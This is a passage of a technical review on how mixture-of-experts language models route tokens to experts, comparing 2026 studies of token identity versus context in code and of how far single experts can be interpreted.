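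On average, such neurons made up 7% of the neurons active for a Python construct in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 10% in DeepSeek-Coder. For Rust, the figures were 22% and 20%. The rest were also active for the bare keyword, which suggests that token identity plays a large role, although some of them may be active for almost any input.

### What changes when languages share their tokens

The short Python function used earlier to illustrate tokens looks like this in Java:

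```java
int total(int[] items) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int x : items) {
        s += x;
    }
    return s;
}
```

Of the 28 units in the Python version, all but `def` and `in` also occur in the Java version. Excluding layout, the Python version has 14 distinct units and the Java version 18, with 12 in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 12/20, or 0.6. Two unrelated programs would share fewer names, but they would still share brackets, operators, digits and keywords such as `for` and `return`, and programmers usually take names from English. Arabic and Korean texts share little beyond digits and some punctuation.

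Programming languages should therefore separate less strongly than human languages in the first and last layers. If vocabulary causes much of the separation, Java and Python should look more like Hindi and Marathi than like English and Dutch. Weaker separation would fit OpenMoE's charts, in which human languages differed more clearly than programming languages.

The sharing in middle layers is more likely to carry over to code, since dense code models also represent equivalent programs similarly in those layers. But similar hidden states don't guarantee that the router will select the same experts. Under top-k routing, a small difference in scores can change which experts are selected, and an average over a whole program hides differences between individual tokens.

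The language-specific neurons show that parts of a model can matter far more to one programming language than to others, but they don't imply that routing would concentrate those parts in one expert. The 315 Go neurons in Llama-3.1-8B average about ten per layer, whereas an expert typically has hundreds or thousands. A mixture-of-experts model could have similar neurons scattered across many experts and no Go expert.

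Shared vocabulary also makes code a better subject for the decisive test, since Arabic and Korean have hardly any words in common to compare.

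## 2026: the same token in different contexts, layer by layer

In April 2026, Hayashi and colleagues did part of that test for a single programming language. They compared the experts for the same token at corresponding places in hundreds of versions of one C function, and reported the overlap layer by layer. This let them measure how far a token in code keeps its experts when the text before it changes. They couldn't show whether the programming language affects routing, because they only used C.

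### One C function in 851 versions

The model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model with 40 layers that selects eight of 256 routed experts in each layer. The team asked it for a C function to sort a million integers, about 80% of them already in order. Wherever several next tokens were plausible, the team let the model continue with each, so the programs formed a tree with a shared beginning. After 30 minutes, the model had completed 851 programs.

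An extra comment in one such program shifts every token after it, so the hundredth token of one program may have nothing to do with the hundredth token of another. Hayashi and colleagues therefore compiled the programs with optimisation switched off and grouped those that produced identical assembly code. Of the 851 programs, 691 compiled. They fell into 189 groups, and the three largest contained 460 programs.

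Programs within a group differed almost only in comments and blank lines, so a standard text-comparison tool could match their corresponding tokens. The model wrote many comments despite instructions in the prompt not to. The team had suppressed its usual reasoning step, and some of the reasoning appeared in comments instead. One program had three lines of comments, while an equivalent program had 112.

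The team also matched tokens between programs from different groups, where the code itself differed. For each matched pair of positions, they calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of experts and averaged it over all layers:

| | Equivalent programs | Non-equivalent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same token | 0.649 | 0.483 |
| Different tokens | 0.179 | 0.175 |

Two sets of eight experts that have $s$ in common have a similarity of $s/(16-s)$. The averages therefore correspond to roughly 6.3 shared experts for the same token in equivalent programs, 5.2 for the same token in non-equivalent programs, and 2.4 for different tokens.

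If routing were a lookup table from tokens to experts, the same token would have a similarity of 1 everywhere. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, between one and two of the eight experts change when little more than the comments differ, and almost three change when the code differs as well. Rounding may account for some of these changes, since the team ran an 8-bit version of the model and a tiny error can change which of two nearly equal scores ranks eighth. But rounding can't explain why the overlap is lower in non-equivalent programs. The programming language can't explain it either, since all the programs are in C, so the difference belongs to the last term of the chain rule, context beyond the language.

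### From the first layer to the last

The averages hide a change with depth:

| Layer | Same token, equivalent | Same token, non-equivalent | Different tokens, equivalent | Different tokens, non-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
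| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.116 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |

In the first layer, the same token keeps about seven of its eight experts when its context changes, while different tokens share little more than one. By the middle layers, the same token keeps about one fewer, and different tokens share one or two more. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates in the early layers and context in the middle ones. They also tested whether the type of attention could explain this pattern, since ten of the model's layers use full attention and the other 30 use a linear form that needs less compute. They found no significant difference between the two types.

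Their figures support a growing influence of context, but "dominates" is too strong, because even in layer 14 the overlap is more than twice as high for the same token as for different tokens. The table also can't separate the effect of the token from that of context, because the same-token pairs also come from matching places in similar programs.

The last layers behave differently here than in the studies of human languages, where languages separated again near the end. The same-token overlap partly recovers after layer 26 in equivalent programs, but reaches its lowest listed value in layer 38 in non-equivalent ones. This may be because late layers respond to the token the model is about to predict, as they do in OLMoE. Equivalent programs usually continue with the same code after a given token, and non-equivalent programs do so less often.

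### How much popular experts explain

Hayashi and colleagues describe the overlap of 0.223 between different tokens in layer 14 as 14 times the chance level. But one expert runs at 67% of positions in that layer, which puts the chance level at about 0.04 or higher, as calculated earlier, so the overlap is at most about five times chance. They report individual experts' popularity only for layer 14. If the middle layers rely more on a few popular experts than the first layer does, the overlap between different tokens would rise towards the middle even if context had no effect.

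Another of their measurements gives a rough idea of how much popularity matters. They took 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to one token and then diverged, and compared the experts at the same number of steps after the fork:

| | Just after the fork | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap for the same token | 0.578 | 0.294 |
| Overlap for different tokens | 0.257 | 0.086 |
| Steps at which both programs have the same token | 20% | 2% |

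After 200 steps, the two programs are mostly at unrelated points in their code. Different tokens at such points still use the popular experts, so the overlap of 0.086 includes the effect of popularity. This is about half of the 0.175 for different tokens at matching places, so popular experts could account for perhaps half of that overlap. The rest needs another explanation, such as shared context or matching places tending to hold similar kinds of token.

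The overlap of 0.294 is the study's best estimate of how much of a token's routing stays the same when its context really changes. It means that between three and four of the eight experts are shared when the token, language and task are the same but the place in the program is different. That is well above the overlap for different tokens, but far below the complete overlap that a lookup table would give. The figure rests on few cases, because the two programs' tokens rarely match so long after the fork, and those that do are probably mostly common ones such as spaces and brackets.

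Multiples of chance are also hard to compare between models. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) compares consecutive tokens, which are usually different but share nearly all their context. Across several models, these tokens have almost twice as many experts in common as they would under random routing. The multiples in the C study are much larger, but the maximum possible multiple depends on the architecture. It is four times chance for a model that selects two of eight experts and 32 times for one that selects eight of 256.

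### Names, brackets and spaces

Hayashi and colleagues also divided the matched positions in equivalent programs by type of token:

| Type | Same token: overlap | Positions | Different tokens: overlap | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 0.685 | 23 | 0.171 | 1,579 |
| Punctuation | 0.668 | 4,856 | 0.152 | 490 |
| Identifier | 0.653 | 11,058 | 0.193 | 7,112 |
| Operator | 0.627 | 208 | 0.132 | 8,835 |
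| Whitespace | 0.594 | 7,697 | 0.125 | 7,409 |
| Comment | 0.553 | 49 | 0.107 | 1,336 |
| Number | 0.522 | 428 | 0.095 | 799 |

They observe that keywords are routed most consistently, but this result comes from only 23 positions. Every one of these C functions contains several keywords, so most keywords evidently weren't labeled as such, and we can conclude little about how they are routed.

In the larger categories, which are more useful, punctuation and identifiers go to the same experts across contexts more consistently than whitespace does. By contrast, in the Mixtral samples that Mistral's researchers coloured by expert, indentation always went to the same experts. A newline or a run of spaces carries little meaning of its own, so its hidden state may depend more on the model's prediction of what comes next.

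Pairs of different identifiers share more experts than other pairs of different tokens, and their overlap rises to 0.235 in layer 14. Hayashi and colleagues take this as a sign that context matters most for the names of variables and functions. However, the router may send two variable names to some of the same experts because they are the same kind of token, regardless of context.

Only 1,336 of about 27,600 mismatched positions are labeled as comments, which is also puzzling because equivalent programs differ almost only in comments and blank lines. The labeling probably treats ordinary words inside comments as identifiers and dashes as operators. If so, much of this half of the table describes English text in comments rather than C code.

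The study uses one prompt and one model, and the matching covers only about 26% of the tokens. Many of the non-equivalent programs are also near-copies. For example, the two largest groups differ only in the order of their last two function calls. Two unrelated C files would probably have a same-token overlap below 0.483.

### Why similar hidden states reach the same experts

Context can affect routing only by changing the hidden state, and Wang and colleagues (also April 2026) examine that step mathematically. The simple inequality given earlier, by which tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores, treats all directions of the hidden state alike. Their Proposition 1 refines it by looking at the directions in which real hidden states differ most. Let $\Pi_r$ be the projection onto the $r$ most important directions in a sample of hidden states, and $I$ the identity matrix.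 Then

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P\,\Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r (h_i - h_j) \rVert + \lVert P (I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

The left side is the difference between the two tokens' router scores. The first term on the right depends on how far apart the tokens are along the important directions and how strongly the router responds to those directions. The second term covers everything else and is small if the hidden states vary little in the remaining directions. In that case, two tokens that are close along the important directions must receive similar scores.

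Very different hidden states can also receive similar scores. Wang and colleagues checked this in the middle layers of five models by comparing all pairs of tokens in 16 samples of web text. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, while pairs with dissimilar hidden states had scores ranging from similar to very different. In their abstract, they call hidden-state similarity both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but their results support only sufficiency.

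Even that needs a qualification, because the proposition covers the experts' scores but not which experts are selected. In another test, on 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions. The highest-scoring expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of the tokens.

This may explain part of the imperfect overlap in equivalent C programs. Jaccard similarity counts all eight experts equally, but the lowest-ranked ones are the most easily replaced and usually have the smallest weights. Two of a token's eight experts could change while the other six still produced most of the layer's output. Weighting the overlap by the router's weights would show whether this happened, but Hayashi and colleagues did not record them.

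### What load balancing does to shared context

Proposition 2 concerns the load-balancing loss. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as a part common to all tokens in the batch plus a part specific to the token:

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

They show that a router that nearly minimises a simplified load-balancing loss must satisfy

$$P\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $c$ is some number and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In words, the common part adds the same amount to every expert's score. Adding 3 to each of the scores 0, 2, 1 and −1 from the first worked example gives 3, 5, 4 and 2, and experts 2 and 3 still win with the same softmax weights. The common part then has no effect on routing.

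The proof assumes small scores and a router trained only to balance load, so the effect should be only partial in a real model. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, the router responds weakly to the direction that its hidden states share. Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without one, doesn't show this suppression. However, the models also differ in other ways, including the optimiser, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

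The proposition may also explain the effect of batch variety that Qiu and colleagues measured. In an all-Python batch, whatever marks the text as Python is part of $\mu$, and the loss trains the router to ignore it. Mixing languages in the batch makes that mark differ from token to token, so it becomes part of $\xi_i$ and the router can use it. Nobody has tested this with programming languages.

### How a router and its experts come to match

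The propositions describe a finished router. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, examine how its rows develop in training. Let $p_e$ be the router's row for expert $e$, and $w_{e,k}$ one row of the weights with which that expert reads its input. When a token with hidden state $h$ passes through the expert, both receive a gradient in the direction of $h$:

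$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial p_e} = \gamma_e\, h, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_{e,k}} = \delta_{e,k}\, h$$

Here $\gamma_e$ and $\delta_{e,k}$ are single numbers that depend on the error. Each step adds some of the hidden state to the row or subtracts some, whichever lowers the loss. An expert that the router did not select receives no such update for that token. Over time, the router's row and the expert's input weights each become a weighted sum of the hidden states that the expert has processed.

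In the loop from the first example, the token `in` had the hidden state (1, 2, −1), and expert 2 had the row (0, 1, 0) and a score of 2. If the expert was helpful and one step of training adds a tenth of the hidden state to its row, the row becomes (0.1, 1.2, −0.1), and expert 2 scores 2.6 the next time the same hidden state occurs. Its score for the `in` of a membership test, with the hidden state (1, 0.5, 0.5), rises by only 0.15. The two uses of `in` begin to separate because their hidden states already differ. If the hidden states were identical, the router could not learn to tell the two uses apart.

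Ahrac and colleagues used the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles to test how well routers match experts. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, experts with higher router scores also tended to respond more strongly to the token. But comparing selected experts with unselected ones gave different results for each model. The comparison covered the two weight matrices with which each expert reads its input. In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly for both matrices in every layer. In the Qwen model, they did so in all 48 layers for one matrix but in only 13 for the other. In the DeepSeek model, they did so in 22 of 40 layers for one matrix and 39 for the other.

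They also removed the component along the router's row from the input to OLMoE's selected experts, while keeping the selection the same. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the model's prediction error by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing each of 32 comparison directions. So the experts use some of the information that the router uses to choose them, although in most layers removing at least one comparison direction raised the error even more.

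To isolate the effect of load balancing, the team trained two models with one billion parameters from the same starting weights. One used a load-balancing loss, and the other adjusted a bias for each expert instead. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The rows are more similar with the loss because it sends every row a gradient in the direction of each token's hidden state, even when the token never reached that row's expert, so all the rows accumulate a common component.

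Proposition 2 is consistent with both this result and Wang and colleagues' finding that the router in gpt-oss-20b suppresses what hidden states have in common, though the two seem to conflict. The proposition requires only that the shared part add the same amount to every expert's score. Whether that amount is close to zero or large, it doesn't affect which experts the router chooses.

If each row of a router mainly summarises the hidden states of the tokens sent to its expert, replacing the row with their average should work nearly as well. Ahrac and colleagues built a router that keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received, and sends each token to the six experts whose averages are closest in direction to the token's own hidden state. Its perplexity on the training text was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for an ordinary learned router with the same bias adjustment.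 The gap was largest when the token to be predicted was rare, and disappeared for the most frequent tokens.

Each expert in such a model handles a region of hidden-state space. Token identity, language and other context can all spread the hidden states apart, and whichever spreads them most at a given layer has the most influence on routing there. Hayashi and colleagues found the strongest effect of token identity in the first layer, where the hidden state is still close to the token's own vocabulary vector.

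### Controlled changes of context

Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about coding, and compared the experts that the word was routed to in gpt-oss-20b. The experts were largely the same in the first layer but overlapped less in later layers. They found the same pattern for a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical setting. These are single examples in a general model, but they hold the token fixed while the topic changes, which OpenMoE's charts did not do.

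In a less direct test, Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 samples of web text and measured the router's confidence, the highest softmax weight that any expert received. Confidence fell in the scrambled texts. A lookup table would give each token the same weights in any order, so the router must respond to something that word order changes.

*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (June 2026) compares routing at special markers, where the token is the same in every answer. Chen and colleagues had each model answer every problem 64 times and looked at the marker that ends an answer in Qwen, or the marker that opens the final answer in gpt-oss. For ten problems from a mathematics competition, they found which answers had the most similar routing at the end marker, and fewer than 5% of these nearest neighbours came from another problem. In gpt-oss, they compared low,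 medium and high reasoning effort, settings that differ only in one line of the instructions, and fewer than 1% of the nearest neighbours came from another setting.

These experts ran while the model was predicting the marker, before reading it. The token just before the marker could differ between answers, and some of the separation could come from that token. The gpt-oss marker is a partial exception because it consists of three tokens. When the model predicts the second and third, it has just read an earlier part of the marker, so the input token is fixed too.

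Nearest neighbours also show whether information is present, but not how much the routing changes. Because the comparison combines all the layers, a small but regular difference in each could separate the problems almost perfectly even if most experts stayed the same. The results therefore fit well with the partial overlaps in the C programs. They rule out a router that depends only on the output token, but they do not show how much context affects the routing.

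Chen and colleagues also applied the method to code. For each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, they read only the routing at the marker that opens the code block, and chose the solution whose routing was most like the others'. Across ten configurations of general models, 65.3% of the chosen programs passed, four percentage points more than with a random choice. So even though the marker is the same, its routing already reflects something about the program the model is about to write.

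### Why OpenMoE seemed to ignore context

All these results conflict with OpenMoE's conclusion that context hardly matters. Wang and colleagues conjecture that OpenMoE was insufficiently trained, but they don't test this.

The OpenMoE paper instead blamed training from scratch combined with routing that settles early, in which case more training would not help. Its charts give this explanation some support, since the routing of its example tokens hardly changed between the first saved version and the last. Ahrac and colleagues likewise found that routers and experts already matched in the earliest version of OLMoE they examined, after 5,000 training steps.

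Hayashi and colleagues suggest that OpenMoE's developers missed the effect because they showed only one layer. This can't be the whole reason, because that layer was the third of four expert layers, where context should already matter.

These explanations may be partly unnecessary, because OpenMoE's charts did not separate a token's occurrences by context. In the C programs, too, a token keeps several of its experts in every layer when its context changes, so a chart like OpenMoE's could make its routing look context-independent. To decide between the explanations, researchers could compare the same token in two contexts at successive stages of one model's training. OLMoE's developers have released the checkpoints needed for this.

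### Authors, prompts and answers

Evidence that context affects routing does not show which kind of context matters. Wang and colleagues measured how three mixture-of-experts models route solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing, then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity.

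The expert lists for solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%. This was no higher than the overlap for solutions to different problems by the same model, and well below the overlap for repeated solutions to one problem by one model. The 60% figure means little by itself, because two random lists would also overlap by 60% if each contained three quarters of the experts. But the comparison shows that the writer of a text can affect expert use as much as the problem does.

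The same could apply to source code. If a benchmark's Python and Java programs come from different authors, a difference in routing might reflect their naming and commenting habits rather than the language. A careful comparison would use programs written in both languages by the same author or model.

Routing also depends on the stage of the conversation. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a general model tuned to follow instructions, pairs of requests that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain, the style of the explanation or the language of the answer. While processing the requests, the model used nearly the same experts for both requests in a pair. Once it began to answer, the experts it used stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. The routing on the prompt did not predict which pairs would diverge.

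The similarity between prompts was even stronger in gpt-oss-20b. A difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts in the later layers, and their routing diverged only as the answer to the question grew longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers are already preparing the output, since gpt-oss begins every answer with the same few formatting tokens. In support of this, the similarity shrank when they removed the formatting that marks the text as a user's message, and they saw no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a general model that doesn't write out its reasoning first.

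Apart from rounding errors, a model computes the same hidden states for a given sequence of tokens whether it is reading or writing them, so it uses the same experts. Routing differs between the two only when the text differs, and with it the tokens that the model is likely to produce next. A researcher who pastes Python and Java files into a prompt could therefore find nearly identical routing in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, even if those layers separate the two languages when the model writes code.

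### Recovering the text from the experts

One result seems to tie routing back to token identity. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that someone who sees only which experts a model used can reconstruct most of the text. They wanted to know whether routing leaks private information, for example when a company spreads a model's experts over several machines and an outsider can see which machines are busy.

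They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into pieces of 32 tokens, and recorded which four of the 32 experts the model selected for each token in each of its 24 layers. Then they trained two decoders to predict the tokens from these records. The first used only the experts for the token it had to predict, and was right 63.1% of the time. The second used the experts for all 32 tokens in the piece, and was right 91.2% of the time.

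The higher figure appears in the paper's abstract, but the lower one is more informative about token identity. A decoder that sees a whole sequence can also use what it has learned about English. Once it has identified "the United States of", it can predict "America" with little information from the next token's experts. The short pieces probably help both decoders too, because no token had more than 31 others before it, which left less context to alter its hidden state than in a long source file.

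Even 63.1% is impressive for a vocabulary of 201,088 entries, but it measures how well the experts predict the token. Routing by token identity would mean the reverse, that the token determines the experts. Suppose `in` goes to experts 1 and 2 in loops and to experts 3 and 4 in membership tests, and no other token uses either pair. The experts would then always reveal that the token was `in`, even though its two uses share no experts. In the notation used earlier, the decoder's success means that $H(T \mid E)$ is small, but routing is a lookup table on the token only if $H(E \mid T)$ is zero.

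The routing also has ample room for both kinds of information. One layer has 35,960 possible sets of four experts, or about 15.1 bits, so 24 layers could carry up to 363 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp's estimates of each layer's actual entropy add up to 206 bits, while identifying one vocabulary entry takes at most 17.6 bits. The layers partly repeat one another, so their combined entropy must be lower than 206 bits, and nobody has measured how much of it the token accounts for.

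The expert choices in layers 1 to 7 carry a lot of information about one another, while those around layer 11 carry much less about the choices in either the early or the late layers. This loosely fits the result for the C programs, where expert choices depended less on the token in the middle layers than in the first layer. The agreement is only loose because the models and texts differ, and mutual information between layers doesn't show what the layers respond to.

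A researcher could adapt the decoder to programming languages by training it on the routing of Python files and testing it on the routing of Java files, counting only the tokens that occur in both. If a token's experts hardly depend on the language, the decoder's accuracy should barely fall.

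## 2026: how far a single expert can be described

Comparing sets of experts shows what routing depends on, but not what any one expert does. Per-expert analysis tries to describe each expert from the tokens it receives or the output it produces. Two papers from 2026 disagree about how well this works. In April, Herbst, Wermter and Lee argued in *The Expert Strikes Back* that most experts have one narrow task that a short label can describe. In October, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde replied in *RouterInterp* that a typical expert handles many unrelated things. Both teams studied general-purpose models on general text that includes some code.

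### One neuron or many

Herbst and colleagues began with neurons. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Because an expert processes only some of the tokens, the team expected its neurons to be shared less than those of a dense model.

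They tested this with k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to recognise a concept. For a concept such as "part of a loop", they took tokens with the concept ($y=1$) and tokens without it ($y=0$), and recorded the activation $h_j$ of every neuron. They ranked the neurons by the difference between the two averages:

$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|$$

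The classifier uses only the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. If it does well with $k=1$, a single neuron is enough to identify the concept. If it needs dozens, the concept is spread over many neurons.

The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the fraction of real cases that the classifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

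The study covered six mixture-of-experts models, six dense models and 58 concepts. Twenty of the concepts came from code, including function definitions, imports, loops, decorators and asynchronous code, but none was a programming language. For each concept, the team trained probes in every layer, and in every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, then kept the best result.

With one neuron, the experts often came close to their best possible score, on code as well as the other categories, while the dense models fell short of theirs. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Among the mixture-of-experts models, those that select a smaller fraction of their experts had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which selects a quarter, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects a sixteenth.

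However, the comparison favours experts. An expert's probe uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so the router has already done part of the sorting, as the team acknowledges. If four fifths of those tokens have the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.89. Unless the team rebalanced the tokens after filtering, some of the experts' advantage may come from the router.

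The best expert also comes from a much larger pool, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. The team started with 5,000 tokens per concept. An evenly used expert in the Qwen model would receive about 310 of them, with fewer than 80 left for the test. If the team picked the best expert by its score on those same test tokens, luck would raise the result. The effect would be largest in the models with the most experts, so it could also explain part of the trend with sparser routing.

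### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, Herbst and colleagues reason, the expert as a whole may have a job that a person can name. To find that job, they needed examples in which the expert has a large effect. Selection alone doesn't guarantee this, because a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero. They therefore ranked tokens by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the hidden state. In the notation used earlier, this is

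$$s_e \,\lVert \mathrm{FFN}_e(h) \rVert$$

In the first worked example, expert 2 returned (1, 0, 2), which has a length of 2.24. Its weight was 0.73, so its contribution had a length of 1.63. Expert 3 returned a longer vector, (0, 4, −1), but its weight was only 0.27, so its contribution had a length of 1.11.

The team ran each model on about two million tokens from the Pile, cut into 32-token snippets, and kept the 40 snippets where each expert's contribution was strongest. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of these snippets, along with the vocabulary entries the expert promoted most, and had it write a label of three to twelve words. The team found these entries with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token.

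The team then scored each label by giving it to the same language model, along with ten more of the expert's 40 snippets and ten snippets from other experts in the same layer. The model had to identify which snippets fitted the label. The team labelled the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and scores above 0.9 were common in the Qwen model.

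Several of the labels concern code:

| Model and layer | Label |
|---|---|
| ERNIE, layer 4 | "Syntactic assignment and definition operators in various programming and configuration languages" |
| ERNIE, layer 4 | "Coding syntax markers including comment delimiters, build tags, and test keywords" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | "Syntactic terminators and delimiters in code and structured data formats" |
| OLMoE, layer 7 | "Syntactic elements and identifiers in structured code and database query declarations" |
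| OLMoE, layer 9 | "Method chaining and property access via dots or closing parentheses in code" |
| OLMoE, layer 9 | "Asynchronous keywords and common programming data types in software development contexts" |

These labels all describe pieces of syntax, and none names a programming language. The procedure can pick out human languages, since one OLMoE label mentions English and German clauses, so it could presumably have reported a Python expert too. But a label based on 20 snippets would easily miss a mild preference for Python.

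The labels are also compatible with routing by token identity. Dots, closing parentheses and equals signs are tokens in the vocabulary, and "in code" may only describe where they are common. The dot expert in layer 9 could be tested with the full stop at the end of an English sentence. If the router sends that full stop to the same expert as the dot in `items.append(x)`, the expert handles dots, not method calls. The scoring step doesn't check this, because the negative examples come from other experts and mostly highlight other tokens.

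Some labels clearly describe more than the tokens an expert receives. Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and its label had a perfect F1 score. Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 groups of similar entries and compared the expert with the average of its layer, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). The expert scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for the tokens it promoted, so it receives a fairly ordinary mix but promotes an unusual one. A chart of received tokens would not show this role, and could equally fail to show that an expert closes blocks in Java.

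The promoted tokens became more distinctive in OLMoE's late layers, which agrees with the earlier finding that those layers respond to the token the model is about to predict. The team also found higher scores with 5,000 vocabulary groups than with ten, and concluded that late experts specialise in narrow tasks instead of broad domains. This argument is weak, because splitting groups tends to raise the score of any expert. Suppose one expert promotes only `}` while its layer promotes `}` and `)` equally. The expert looks average if both symbols belong to one "brackets" group, but specialised if each has its own group.

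### What the attribution test measures

A label can describe an expert's tokens correctly even if the expert has little effect on the model's predictions. Herbst and colleagues therefore took ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 short texts per expert, using only the expert's label. Every text has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

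They measured each expert's contribution to the target's score by direct logit attribution. Since every layer adds its output to the hidden state, the final score is approximately a sum with a separate term for each expert's output. In most texts, the labelled expert was either the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight.

The second of these categories is easy to satisfy. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all must be among the top eight. The control result is also not very striking. On texts written for other experts, the router did not select the labelled expert in 80% of cases, but because it selects only eight of 64 experts, an evenly used expert would go unselected for 87.5% of all tokens.

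The contrast with each expert's own texts, on which the expert ran consistently, shows that the labels predict routing in new text. The labels don't establish that the model needs the expert, because attribution calculates its contribution without removing it. The team recommends confirming labels with ablations, in which researchers switch an expert off.

In one of the failed labels, Gemini described an expert in OLMoE's layer 11 as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.". The same expert also completes ordinary words such as "Answers", predicts the colon after a drive letter in a file path and continues web addresses. The scorer recognised only 30% of its snippets. Herbst and colleagues treat this as a mistake by the labelling model, but an expert with several unrelated functions would produce the same low score.

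### Many features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues think such experts are the norm. Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They call this domain specialisation when an expert's topics are related and superposed specialisation when they are not.

They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, whereas closely related ones would often compete for the same neurons. Second, load balancing over small batches spreads each subject over many experts, which is also how Zoph and colleagues explained their multilingual experts.

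To find an expert's topics, the team used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

TopK keeps only the largest entries, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active for each token, depending on the version. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a mention of bruises.

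The team then had to find out which features lead the router to a given expert. They defined the expert's margin as

$$m_e = g_e - \tau_e$$

where $g_e$ is its router score and $\tau_e$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the first worked example, the scores were 0, 2, 1 and −1, and the router selected two experts. Expert 3 had a score of 1, and the second-highest score among the others was 0, so its margin was 1. Expert 1 had a margin of −1. Apart from ties, the margin is positive exactly when the router selects the expert.

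For each feature, they estimated how much the margin would fall without it. They then compared the feature's average support for the expert on tokens routed to that expert with its average support on other tokens. This favours features that explain the router's choice rather than features that are active everywhere. Each feature could belong to only one expert.

The cluster test uses an expert's 20 most important features. The team generated a short description of each feature from the text that activates it most, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were random, the expected number of clusters would be

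$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

because each cluster has a probability of $(49/50)^{20}$ of receiving none of them. The measured average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but only about a third of the way from random features to a single cluster.

The test is better at ruling out a narrow specialist than a broad one. A Python expert might have features for imports, loops and string formatting, which could easily fall into three clusters. The chance level also assumes clusters of equal size. If some are much larger than others, random features would occupy fewer than 16.6 clusters, and the experts would look even less coherent compared with chance.

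The individual descriptions show more directly how unrelated an expert's features can be. One expert responds to spices and herbs and also to C/C++ preprocessor directives, which are lines such as `#include <stdio.h>` that the compiler handles before the rest of the program. Someone who tested this expert only on source code, where spices almost never appear, could reasonably call it a C expert, but on general text that label would leave out much of what it does. Tests that use only code can therefore make experts look more specialised than they are.

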